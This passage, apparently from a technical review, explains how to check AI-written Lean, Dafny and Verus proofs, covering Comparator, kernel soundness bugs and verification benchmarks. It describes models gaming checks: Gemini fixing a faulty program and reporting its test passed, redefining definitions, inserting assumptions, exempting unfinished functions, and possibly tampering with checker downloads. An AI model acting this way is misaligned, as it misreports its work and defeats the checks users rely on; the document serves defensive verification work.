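Replay also takes time, so the service in *AXLE* leaves it out. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a gap but considers it rarely a problem with typical AI-generated proofs. Skipping replay is reasonable for sorting through thousands of drafts, but riskier when the result serves as a training reward.

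### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

A reviewer who compares theorems by eye can miss a change in a definition they depend on. If the model redefined `sumTo n` as n(n − 1)/2, the text of `sumTo_correct` would stay the same, but the proof would no longer be about the user's program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a similar mistake in testing, in which an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed.

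Comparator, the tool that EasyProver uses for its final check, makes this comparison automatically. It comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. The user writes a challenge file containing the definitions and the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The file with `sumTo` above would do. The model supplies a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs. As the documentation in Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then works in five steps:

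1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the running code can change, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution. From here on it uses only the exported data, so the solution has no further chance to run code.
3. It checks that each theorem's statement is identical in the two files, along with every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
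4. It checks that the proofs use only axioms from a list the user has approved.
5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel.

The third step would catch both the extra condition and the new definition of `sumTo`. If all the steps succeed, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the same theorems as the challenge, that the proofs use only the approved axioms, and that the kernel accepts them. The guide recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, with an option to repeat the replay in several independently written kernels.

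SafeVerify, an older tool, makes checks similar to Comparator's. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, used both on Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to settle 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences. SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 conjectures and Comparator to 144. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of time or memory. The tools agreed on the other 142 accepted solutions, which is reassuring because they are independent. SafeVerify also works where Comparator's sandbox does not run. *h1* (2026), which describes a Lean prover, chose SafeVerify partly for that reason and compiled each submission in isolation.

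### What Comparator's guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the user controls some of them.

| Assumption | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| The challenge file and everything it imports have the intended meaning | Write or review them in a trusted environment |
| Nobody has compiled the solution on this machine before | Start from a clean machine, since an earlier build could have altered the challenge |
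| Code in the solution cannot escape from the sandbox | Follow the setup instructions, which guard against a known weakness, and run Comparator without administrator rights |
| At least one of the kernels in use rejects a false proof | Use several kernels |
| Comparator itself works correctly | Keep it up to date |
| Lean's logic is consistent | Nothing, in practice |

Adamczewski and Bloom meet the second condition by using two containers without network access. The model works in one, and Comparator runs in the other with a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so any changes the model makes to its own copy of Lean, the library or the theorem don't affect the check.

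The condition about kernels matters in practice. According to release notes in The Lean Language Reference, some kernel bugs, since fixed, also affected checks through Comparator.

### Tasks that leave a definition open

Comparator can compare a definition only if the challenge contains it, and some tasks require the model to supply one. In an example from the documentation, the user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The challenge leaves a statement A undefined and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if A is true. The user expects the model to define A as either True or False, but the model can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and then prove the equivalence in one step.

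Comparator accepts this solution. For an open definition, it checks the name, the type and the axioms, but it cannot check whether the definition answers the question. According to the documentation, every task of this kind therefore needs another reviewer, possibly a person. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the problem by fixing the conjecture and its negation in advance and requiring their models to prove one of them.

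Vericoding cannot avoid this problem as easily, because the program itself is an open definition. If the challenge leaves `sumTo` open and keeps the theorem, the model can define `sumTo n` as n(n − 1)/2 and prove the theorem immediately. That definition is a good program here, and faster than the loop. But leaving the program open also lets the model copy the answer from the specification, a shortcut that WybeCoder uses a judge model to try to detect.

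With `Classical.choice`, a model can give an even emptier answer by defining the result as some value that satisfies the postcondition, without any way of computing that value. The kernel accepts the definition, but no computer can run it. The axiom does no harm in a proof about a program that already runs. A reviewer should therefore read the program that fills an open definition, run it on several inputs and time it on a large one.

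### What a person still has to read

The checks can remove the need to read the proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and passed a kernel replay, and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The project used Lean 4.33.1, which had the bug behind the Fermat "proof", but that bug could not affect a proof without native evaluation.

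The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Comparator and a second tool had matched the theorem to the statement in Mathlib. Experts had already examined that statement. Most program specifications haven't been examined this way, so the reviewer has to examine the specification as well.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains which parts of a project a reviewer needs to read. The reviewer should compare the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, with the original claim. Lemmas with complete proofs don't need this review, because even a strange lemma cannot make a proved theorem false. Lemmas with unfinished proofs do, because they have not yet been shown to be true.

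Mickus and Petkevičius applied this rule to a project on fast methods for multiplying whole numbers, which has ten main goals. The project's website listed five as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. The number of theorems proved was no better a measure of progress. In one session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none helped close the goal it was working on.

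The session also shows why definitions need checking. The model wrote 12^(1/7) for the seventh root of 12, but Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1. Lean also defines x/0 as 0 instead of reporting an error. A specification for a program that averages a list could therefore require 0 for an empty list, even though nobody chose that result.

### Dafny and Verus

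Dafny and Verus have no equivalent of a replay, because they rely on an SMT solver's verdict and give the user no separate proof that another checker could check. The best substitute is to run the verifier again in an isolated environment, with a trusted copy of the tool and its settings. This catches a false report of success, but it still relies on the same solver.

The reviewer must then look for anything the verifier accepted without proof. Both languages have an `assume` command, which developers use to put off part of a proof, much as Lean users write `sorry`. If the summation program ends by assuming that s = n(n − 1)/2, the verifier accepts the postcondition whatever the loop does. An assumption that can never be true is worse, because the verifier then accepts everything after it. Verus's `admit` has that effect. Dafny also lets users declare a lemma as an axiom or turn off verification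 for a single method.

Code that the verifier does not check needs the same attention. Real programs call libraries that nobody has verified, so Dafny (with `extern`) and Verus (with `external_body`) let users attach a specification to a function and tell the verifier not to check its body. If an unchecked sorting function is specified to return a sorted list, every proof that uses the function depends on it doing so. If the specified result is impossible, the verifier will accept any claim about the code after the call. A model that cannot verify a function may also exempt it this way, which can hide unfinished work.

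Searching for these commands is less reliable than Lean's axiom check, because the search finds only the commands on its list, while a reviewer using Lean approves three axioms and rejects all others. Ma and colleagues' audit had the same weakness. Dafny's `audit` command helps by reporting the unproved assumptions it finds in a program.

In Dafny, too, the reviewer needs a trusted copy of the specification, including any functions it refers to. A model can add an extra precondition such as n ≤ 1 as easily in Dafny as in Lean, and the verifier will not flag it. After comparing the model's version with the trusted copy, the reviewer should have a short list of assumptions and unchecked functions, and should ask for a reason for each. The reviewer can at least test an unchecked function by running it on many random inputs and comparing the results with its specification.

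## Errors in the checker and in the software around it

Every check on a Lean proof ends with a kernel, a program that can itself have soundness bugs. In 2026 AI models proved good at finding such bugs in both Rocq and Lean. A researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because soundness bugs had already been reported periodically in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mainly for speed, and these introduced some bugs.

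### Two kernel bugs in one week

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check one kind of definition for variables that refer to nothing. A malicious file could use this to prove False, and therefore any other statement. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), which fixed the bug on 22 July, the attack works only if the malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected because it gives the kernel only exported data. Code running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted, so the bug added little risk.

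The next bug was more serious and was found through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes much of the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

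The fault concerned nested inductive types, data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree with a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one, and the translation dropped unused parameters before the kernel had checked them. Lean's normal front end catches the error, so an honest user would not run into the bug. An attacker can exploit it with a file that passes the faulty definition directly to the kernel.

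Comparator would not have caught this bug if it used only Lean's own kernel. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug even through Comparator. Unlike Hulin's bug, it did not depend on running code, so exporting the proof as data gave no protection.

The developers then looked for related faults. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), from 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel and related code, including the two fixes from July. Five of the changes corrected definite soundness faults. Two of those faults, the Collatz bug and one in how the kernel recognizes which types are propositions, affected users of Comparator.

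### Testing the case for a second kernel

The obvious protection is to check each proof with a second kernel, but this can also fail. The main alternative kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Kumar's file also passed a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

De Moura nevertheless argues that independent kernels still offer protection. The false proof needed a different bug in each kernel to pass both. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the latest nanoda would have rejected the proof. De Moura advises keeping both kernels up to date.

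The argument is very strong for accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, only one flawed proof in a million would pass both.

The calculation is different for an attacker, who can search for a bug in each kernel and then write one proof that uses both. The two bugs in the Collatz case were unrelated. Lean's kernel failed to check an expression, while nanoda checked it but did not verify the name of a type inside it. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. The effort of such an attack is closer to the sum of two searches, so a second kernel makes it harder, but by much less than multiplying the two small probabilities of an accidental failure would suggest.

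The searches for bugs may not be independent either. Kumar thinks the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner's explanation is that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If so, the same model can search every kernel, and a public report of a bug in one helps it attack users who have not updated.

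In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three faults, using the company's internal models. These faults provide a better test of independence, and Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe how other checkers handled them.

| Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's test for equal expressions could give different answers depending on earlier questions | nanoda caught both false proofs based on it, as did lean-inductive-models, a new checker by Breitner |
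| The kernel sometimes decided that an expression was not a proposition when it should have rejected the expression | nanoda accepted the false proof too, but Lean's developers believe that the checker Lean4Lean does not have the bug |
| A counter used in managing memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda and other kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

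The fault with propositions is the most damaging to de Moura's premise. In the Collatz case the attacker needed a different bug for each kernel, but here a proof that exploited a fault in Lean's kernel also passed nanoda. People who write a second kernel often follow the first one's methods, so they can repeat its mistakes even if they share no code. It was also hard to predict which kernels would have the fault. Carneiro's Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because it closely follows the official kernel, yet it seems not to have had this one.

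The last fault in the table was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory and other basic operations while a Lean program runs. Lean's kernel depends on the runtime, so corrupted memory could make the kernel accept a false proof even if its own logic was right. A second kernel written in Lean would depend on the same runtime. The release notes for Lean 4.33.1, which fixed all three faults on 21 August 2026, mention a similar dependence on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP had bugs that could produce unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. Kernels that do not use GMP would catch such results.

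On this evidence, a second kernel is worth using, ideally one that shares as little software with Lean as possible. However, a Hacker News commenter pointed out that if users download a new nanoda every day, a model trying to get a proof accepted might tamper with the download instead of looking for a kernel bug. The checking machine therefore needs a trusted way to get updates.

### Paulson's objection

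Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he asks why the kernel contained such complicated machinery at all. He also notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

The alternative goes back to Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s, which Paulson (2025) describes in *50 years of proof assistants*. In LCF, a theorem was a value of a protected data type, and the only way to create one was to apply the logic's inference rules to axioms or existing theorems. All other code, including the automation, stayed outside the protected part, so a bug in that code could not create a theorem. A system built this way also does not have to store the proof, since the theorem's existence is enough to show that it was proved.

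HOL Light, a modern proof assistant with this design, has a kernel of about 500 lines. The kernel has no built-in support for recursive functions. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler principles and evaluates them by having the kernel check each equation. Lean and Rocq instead store every proof as an object that the kernel checks. Paulson complains that only systems with stored proofs seem to need so much in the kernel.

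On Hacker News, other users of proof assistants, not Lean's developers, gave two main reasons for the larger kernel. The first is that if a system keeps its proofs, they have to stay reasonably small, and a kernel that can compute makes them much smaller. For example, a Lean proof that `sumTo 1000` is 499,500 can have the kernel calculate the value, whereas a proof that spelled out every equation would have thousands of steps. The second is that Lean and Rocq are also programming languages, and their users want to run the functions they reason about. A kernel that evaluates recursive functions must also check that they are properly defined and that they terminate.

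One commenter considered this trade-off outdated because people can now formalize mathematics quickly, and preferred a simple core with extensions that are themselves proved correct. Under a similar proposal on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's forum, users would supply ordinary definitions for a new data type and its rules. The kernel would check that these fit, so users would not have to trust the kernel's own construction.

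The bugs of 2026 support Paulson's diagnosis. Carneiro names three features that Lean 4 added to its kernel: arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types, and projections, which give direct access to the fields of a structure. The Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, the matching bug in nanoda was in projections, and the fault with propositions allowed a forbidden projection. The GMP problem came with the arithmetic. Lean 3's clean record is weaker evidence, because nobody had models like these to attack it with.

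Storing proofs led to a larger kernel, but it has the large advantage of letting a separate program recheck them. Nanoda does this with proofs exported from Lean. Without stored proofs, a reviewer can rerun the original proof script, but that uses the same kernel.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of Lean checkers. In late November 2026 it ran 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Declining a test does not count as a mistake, so a small checker can leave out features without being called unsound.

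Lean Kernel Arena keeps known bugs as permanent tests. *Test "nested-unused-param"* reproduces the Collatz fault, and nanoda and the nightly version of Lean's kernel now reject it. *Test "nat-rec-rules"* comes from an older mistake in nanoda. When a Lean file defines a data type, it also supplies rules for computing with it, which a checker should compare with rules it works out itself. A checker that compares the supplied rules with themselves will accept any rules. Nanoda made this mistake and accepted a false proof until Bailey's project fixed the bug.

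| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, out of 150 | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 63 seconds |

The times are calculated from processor instruction counts so that they are comparable across machines. Nano-lean checks all of Mathlib in about a minute, so checking time is no longer a good reason to rely on one kernel.

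Nine of the 36 checkers wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof, which shows that kernels are easy to get wrong. A perfect score is less informative. It shows that a checker avoids these particular mistakes, but most developers can see the tests and fix their checkers until they pass. There are also fewer independent kernels than entries. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm are two builds of the same version of one program.

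### How much of Lean4Lean has a proof

A kernel could also be proved correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean partly to make this possible, and has proved the main body of the checker correct. The proof centres on four functions. One works out an expression's type, one decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, and two simplify expressions. It shows, for example, that if the equality function returns "true" for two well-formed expressions, they are equal under Lean's rules. Like a proof of partial correctness, it covers only runs that return an answer. Lean4Lean stops with an error if its calls are nested more than 1,000 deep, but this limit is enough for all of Mathlib.

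The largest gap in Carneiro's proof is the step that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. Every kernel needs this step, but the proof shows only that the checker works for a fixed set of existing definitions. The proof also does not yet cover inductive types or projections, where the two Collatz bugs were, so the finished part could not have prevented them.

Some of the mathematics behind the proof is also incomplete. The proof depends, for instance, on the claim that an expression cannot have two genuinely different types. An earlier proof of this claim contained an error, so the claim is now a conjecture, though Carneiro still thinks it is true. Other arguments for the soundness of Lean's logic do not depend on it, but they do not fully cover Lean 4, because its new features changed the logic as well as the code.

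Lean4Lean can provide a proof that the code follows Lean's rules. Even when finished, that proof could not establish unconditionally that Lean is sound, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The unfinished work has already exposed one bug. Every Lean expression carries a stored number that shows whether it contains unbound variables. In an extremely deep expression this number could overflow, and the error handling then continued with 0, which means "no unbound variables". Carneiro found the bug when he could not complete a proof about the number, and he then used it to construct a false theorem that Lean would accept. The developers fixed this soundness bug after he reported it. Lean4Lean performs the same steps in the same order as the C++ kernel, so proofs about one are good evidence about the other, but this similarity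 also makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check.

### A proved program that still had bugs

If the kernel is right, the theorem is true, but a program can still fail in ways that the theorem does not cover. The clearest example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte.

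This would also be true of a library whose two functions returned their input unchanged, but Lean-zip has other theorems about the compression method and checksums.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a Claude agent tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to make it fail. To keep the agent from giving up early, the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation that would have shown it the code had been proved correct. The experimenter also removed optional links to the original C library. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times while other tools checked for invalid memory use. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

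The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, which is a good result for a kind of program with a long history of them. But Lean manages memory automatically, so ordinary Lean code without any theorems would probably have avoided most of them too, and the test included no unverified Lean version for comparison. The test also looked mainly for crashes and memory faults, so it adds little to the theorems' much stronger evidence that the output is correct.

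The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. It was in the part of Lean's runtime that reserves memory for arrays. That code added a few bytes to the requested size, and for an enormous request the sum wrapped around to a very small number. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this bug, so it could affect programs unrelated to compression. No theorem in lean-zip covered the runtime's arithmetic.

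The other bug was a crash in lean-zip itself, in the code that reads ZIP archives. That code used the file size stated in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file with an impossibly large stated size made the program run out of memory. The standard `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual file. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this part. The blog post compares this with a 2011 test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

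A user told that a library "has been verified" could easily assume that the archive reader was included. Users can avoid this mistake by asking for a list of the functions that the theorems cover and treating the rest as ordinary code.

### What a second kernel can catch

A second kernel checks the same proof of the same statement, so it can catch mistakes in the first kernel's checking, but not mistakes in what the theorem covers or in the software that later runs the program.

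| Error | Can a second kernel catch it? |
|---|---|
| A bug in the code of one kernel | Yes, unless the second has the same bug or the proof also exploits a different one |
| A fault in the runtime or number library beneath the kernel | Yes, if the second kernel does not use the same software |
| A false axiom from native evaluation, as in the Fermat "proof" from Trail of Bits | Not by rechecking the proof, but it can refuse any axiom that is not on an approved list |
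| An inconsistency in Lean's logic | No, because a kernel that follows the rules correctly will accept the proof |
| A specification that is too weak or describes the wrong task | No |
| A fault in the compiler or runtime when the finished program runs | No |
| A bug in code that no theorem covers | No |

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, users can set which axioms nanoda permits, so the same run can deal with the first and third rows. For the last two rows, the useful check is to fuzz the compiled program, including its unverified parts, with the kinds of input an attacker might send.

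## Reading a reported verification rate

Reported verification rates are easy to misread. A 90% rate might refer to proofs about programs that people had already written and specified, or to whole programs that a model generated from a paragraph of prose. It might also count every program the verifier accepted, including those whose specifications didn't constrain the result.

### What the model receives and what it has to write

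In a proof-only task, the model receives a program and its specification and writes the proof. In a program-and-proof task, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. In an end-to-end task, it receives a prose description and writes the specification, program and proof. As Sosso and colleagues point out, most benchmarks supply the specification.

Breen and colleagues tested their Dafny system on two of these tasks. DafnyBench is a proof-only benchmark of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed. The system restored enough of these annotations to verify 92.7% of the programs. On the 250 competition problems, where it also had to write the programs, it verified 56.4%. The gap reflects both the added work of writing programs and the different problems.

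*VeriContest*, the benchmark of 1,006 competition problems for Verus, allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same problems for several tasks. Each problem has a prose description, a specification checked by experts, Rust code, a proof and test cases. The table shows how often three models succeeded in a single attempt.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
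| Write the code from the prose | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Write the specification from the prose | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
| Add a proof to the given code and specification | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Write all three from the prose | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The end-to-end scores are low because a model has to get all three parts right for the same problem. If success on each part were independent, GPT-5.5's expected end-to-end score would be the product of its first three scores, 7.7%, which is close to the 6.8% it achieved.

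The benchmark scores a specification by comparing it with the reference. For preconditions, a model tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Postconditions are harder to compare, so a tool called Post2Exe translates each one into an executable Rust program. This program should accept the correct output in every positive test and reject the wrong output in every negative test. A typical problem has about 270 positive tests and 2,600 negative ones. The wrong outputs come from deliberately broken versions of the code and from small changes to correct outputs.

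One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array. Post2Exe exposed an early reference postcondition that accepted the invalid answer [−9, −8]. The tool could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and experts reviewed the rest by hand. Like the checks in LeetProof, Post2Exe can miss an error that no test triggers.

### Acceptance, a link to the specification, and fidelity

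Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three properties that a single verification rate can blur together:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **A link to the specification:** the program promises something that the specification defines.
- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a separate specification file defines a predicate called `MaxCorrect`. If the program has no postcondition, Dafny can accept it whatever number it returns, because nothing connects it to `MaxCorrect`. Using `MaxCorrect` as the postcondition makes that connection, but if `MaxCorrect` requires only a result of at least 0, a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] will still pass.

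To test for the link, Vempaty and colleagues use an ensures-binding check, named after Dafny's keyword for a postcondition. For a method with postconditions E₁ to Eₙ and a specification file S, the check passes if

n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ mentions a predicate or function defined in S.

The check only reads the program text, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

Vempaty and colleagues applied it to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny translates the program into Python. They rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark.

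| Stage | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,640 | |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 | 99.1% of attempts |
| Accepted, with any postcondition | 86 | 5.3% of accepted programs |
| Accepted, with a postcondition tied to the specification | About 31 | 1.9% of accepted programs |

The other 1,539 accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would terminate, but it had proved nothing general about their results. Most were probably right, since 94.2% passed HumanEval's tests, but that evidence comes from the tests, not the proof. On two other sets of Python problems, about a tenth of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and 2.7% in one set and 2.3% in the other had one tied to the specification.

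Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing link does not show that a proof is empty. For example, a program that adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1 might have the postcondition s = n(n − 1)/2. This describes the result completely but fails the check because it uses nothing from the specification file. A postcondition that used a predicate from that file would pass even if the predicate were always true. The original pipeline also never asked the model for postconditions. Its example prompt contains a method without any, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

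The 1.9% therefore measures a convention the pipeline was not designed to follow. The 5.3% is more informative, because Dafny cannot prove that a result is right if the program does not specify what it should be. Together, the figures show that the pipeline's 99.1% acceptance rate does not measure how often its code is proved correct, but they are not evidence against the code itself.

### Linked programs that fail tests

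Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the ensures-binding check. They used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to write verified Dafny programs and translate them into Rust, then ran hidden tests on the results. The problems were the 208 basic exercises in MBPP-Rust and the 687 LeetCode problems in an earlier version of VeriContest.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed tests | Share of verified programs | Share of attempts |
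|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 | 11.48% | 5.96% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 | 14.82% | 3.33% |

These failures could come from weak specifications, faults in the translation to Rust, mistakes in the expected answers, or programs that are too slow. Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes. Causes other than weak specifications may matter a lot, because when Breen and colleagues tested their verified programs, every failure came from a time or memory limit.

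The tests also miss weak specifications, because a program can be correct even if its specification is too weak to guarantee it. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks against the reference.

The same 6,870 attempts give three different success rates. VCG fully verified 22.5% of them, 19.2% were verified and passed the tests, and 7.8% met both conditions and had a specification that matched the reference. The 7.8% is higher than the 5.5% published for GPT-5.5 on these problems, but Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets and repair procedures differed.

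*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between acceptance and fidelity in Verus. Five models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 tasks, using four workflows. The researchers examined 7,081 accepted results by checking that the specification was not trivial, running it on right and wrong examples, and trying to prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. In one failure, the task was to return a shortest list from a collection, but the specification constrained only the length, so given [1, 2] and [3], it accepted [9].

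The remaining 57.7% were not all wrong, since a solver can fail to prove that two equivalent specifications match. The published counts imply that about 24% of the accepted results had stronger evidence against them, usually a counterexample. Reviewers also found possible defects in 36 of the 61 references they examined most closely.

Acceptance rates were also unreliable for ranking models. With one workflow, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's results about 24 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Maverick's, but there was no clear difference in how often the two models' specifications matched the references.

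### The same specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Success rates in different languages are hard to compare if the tasks also differ. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, including balanced-tree operations and finding the largest flow through a network. The models had to write both the program and the proof, and could revise them after seeing error messages.

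After the verifier accepted an answer, a judge model checked whether the program used the requested algorithm. The first figure in each table cell is the share the verifier accepted, and the second is the share that also passed the judge.

| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4%, 42.9% | 14.3%, 11.7% | 23.4%, 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8%, 40.3% | 26.0%, 24.7% | 9.1%, 7.8% |
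| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0%, 13.5% | 7.7%, 7.0% | 12.6%, 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2%, 28.6% | 13.0%, 10.4% | 26.0%, 14.3% |

The judge rejected some answers for cheating, such as assuming a contradiction or leaving `sorry` in a Lean proof, and others for using a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Separate figures for the two kinds of rejection would have been more useful, because cheating proves nothing, while a simpler algorithm can still satisfy the specification.

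Dafny was easiest for every model, only partly because of its solver. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Verus programs must handle the limits of machine integers and Rust's memory rules. Gemini fixed most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds and could then work on the logic, but in Verus these errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In Lean it often cited lemmas that did not exist or misapplied real ones. Keeping the specifications aligned across languages also meant writing some of them in a style unnatural in Lean, which may have lowered the Lean scores.

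These scores apply to particular models and budgets, and the Lean scores have become outdated fastest. EasyProver, the system from Ganguly and colleagues, later solved all 77 problems in Lean, though it only had to supply the proofs.

### Proofs inside whole repositories

Most benchmark programs fit in one file, but proofs in a real project depend on definitions and lemmas spread over many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories, covering subjects such as compilers, programming languages and cryptographic protocols. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on 38 definitions and lemmas elsewhere in its project, compared with 3 for a task in VERINA.

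Xin and colleagues gave the models either a selection of relevant material or the full repository. They based the selection on what the original human proof used, so it represents a best case. The general models had eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three repairs per attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematical proofs, also had eight attempts, but no repairs.

| Model | Selected material | Full repository |
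|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The best model still failed on 59% of the theorems when it was given the relevant material, so finding that material was only part of the difficulty. The full-repository test was easier than a real search in one respect, because when a repository was too large for the model's context, Xin and colleagues put the relevant material in first and filled the remaining space with other declarations. Even so, Gemini's success rate was about 44% in the 21 smaller repositories and 11% in the two largest. Theorems at the end of long chains of definitions were the least likely to be solved.

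Newer agents do far better on part of this benchmark. Xin and colleagues also tested an easier subset of 100 theorems, in which the prover could see the earlier lemmas in the same file. With those lemmas, Aristotle proved 69 and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65; without them, Gemini proved 41. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that current agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of the same theorems. The paper's own agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, or 96 if proofs with disallowed axioms are excluded. These results suggest that the scores in the table may be badly out of date, but the size of the gap is unknown because the study did not test the full set of 500.

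### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

The best-known figures in the field come from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write programs and proofs for them. The success rates were 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

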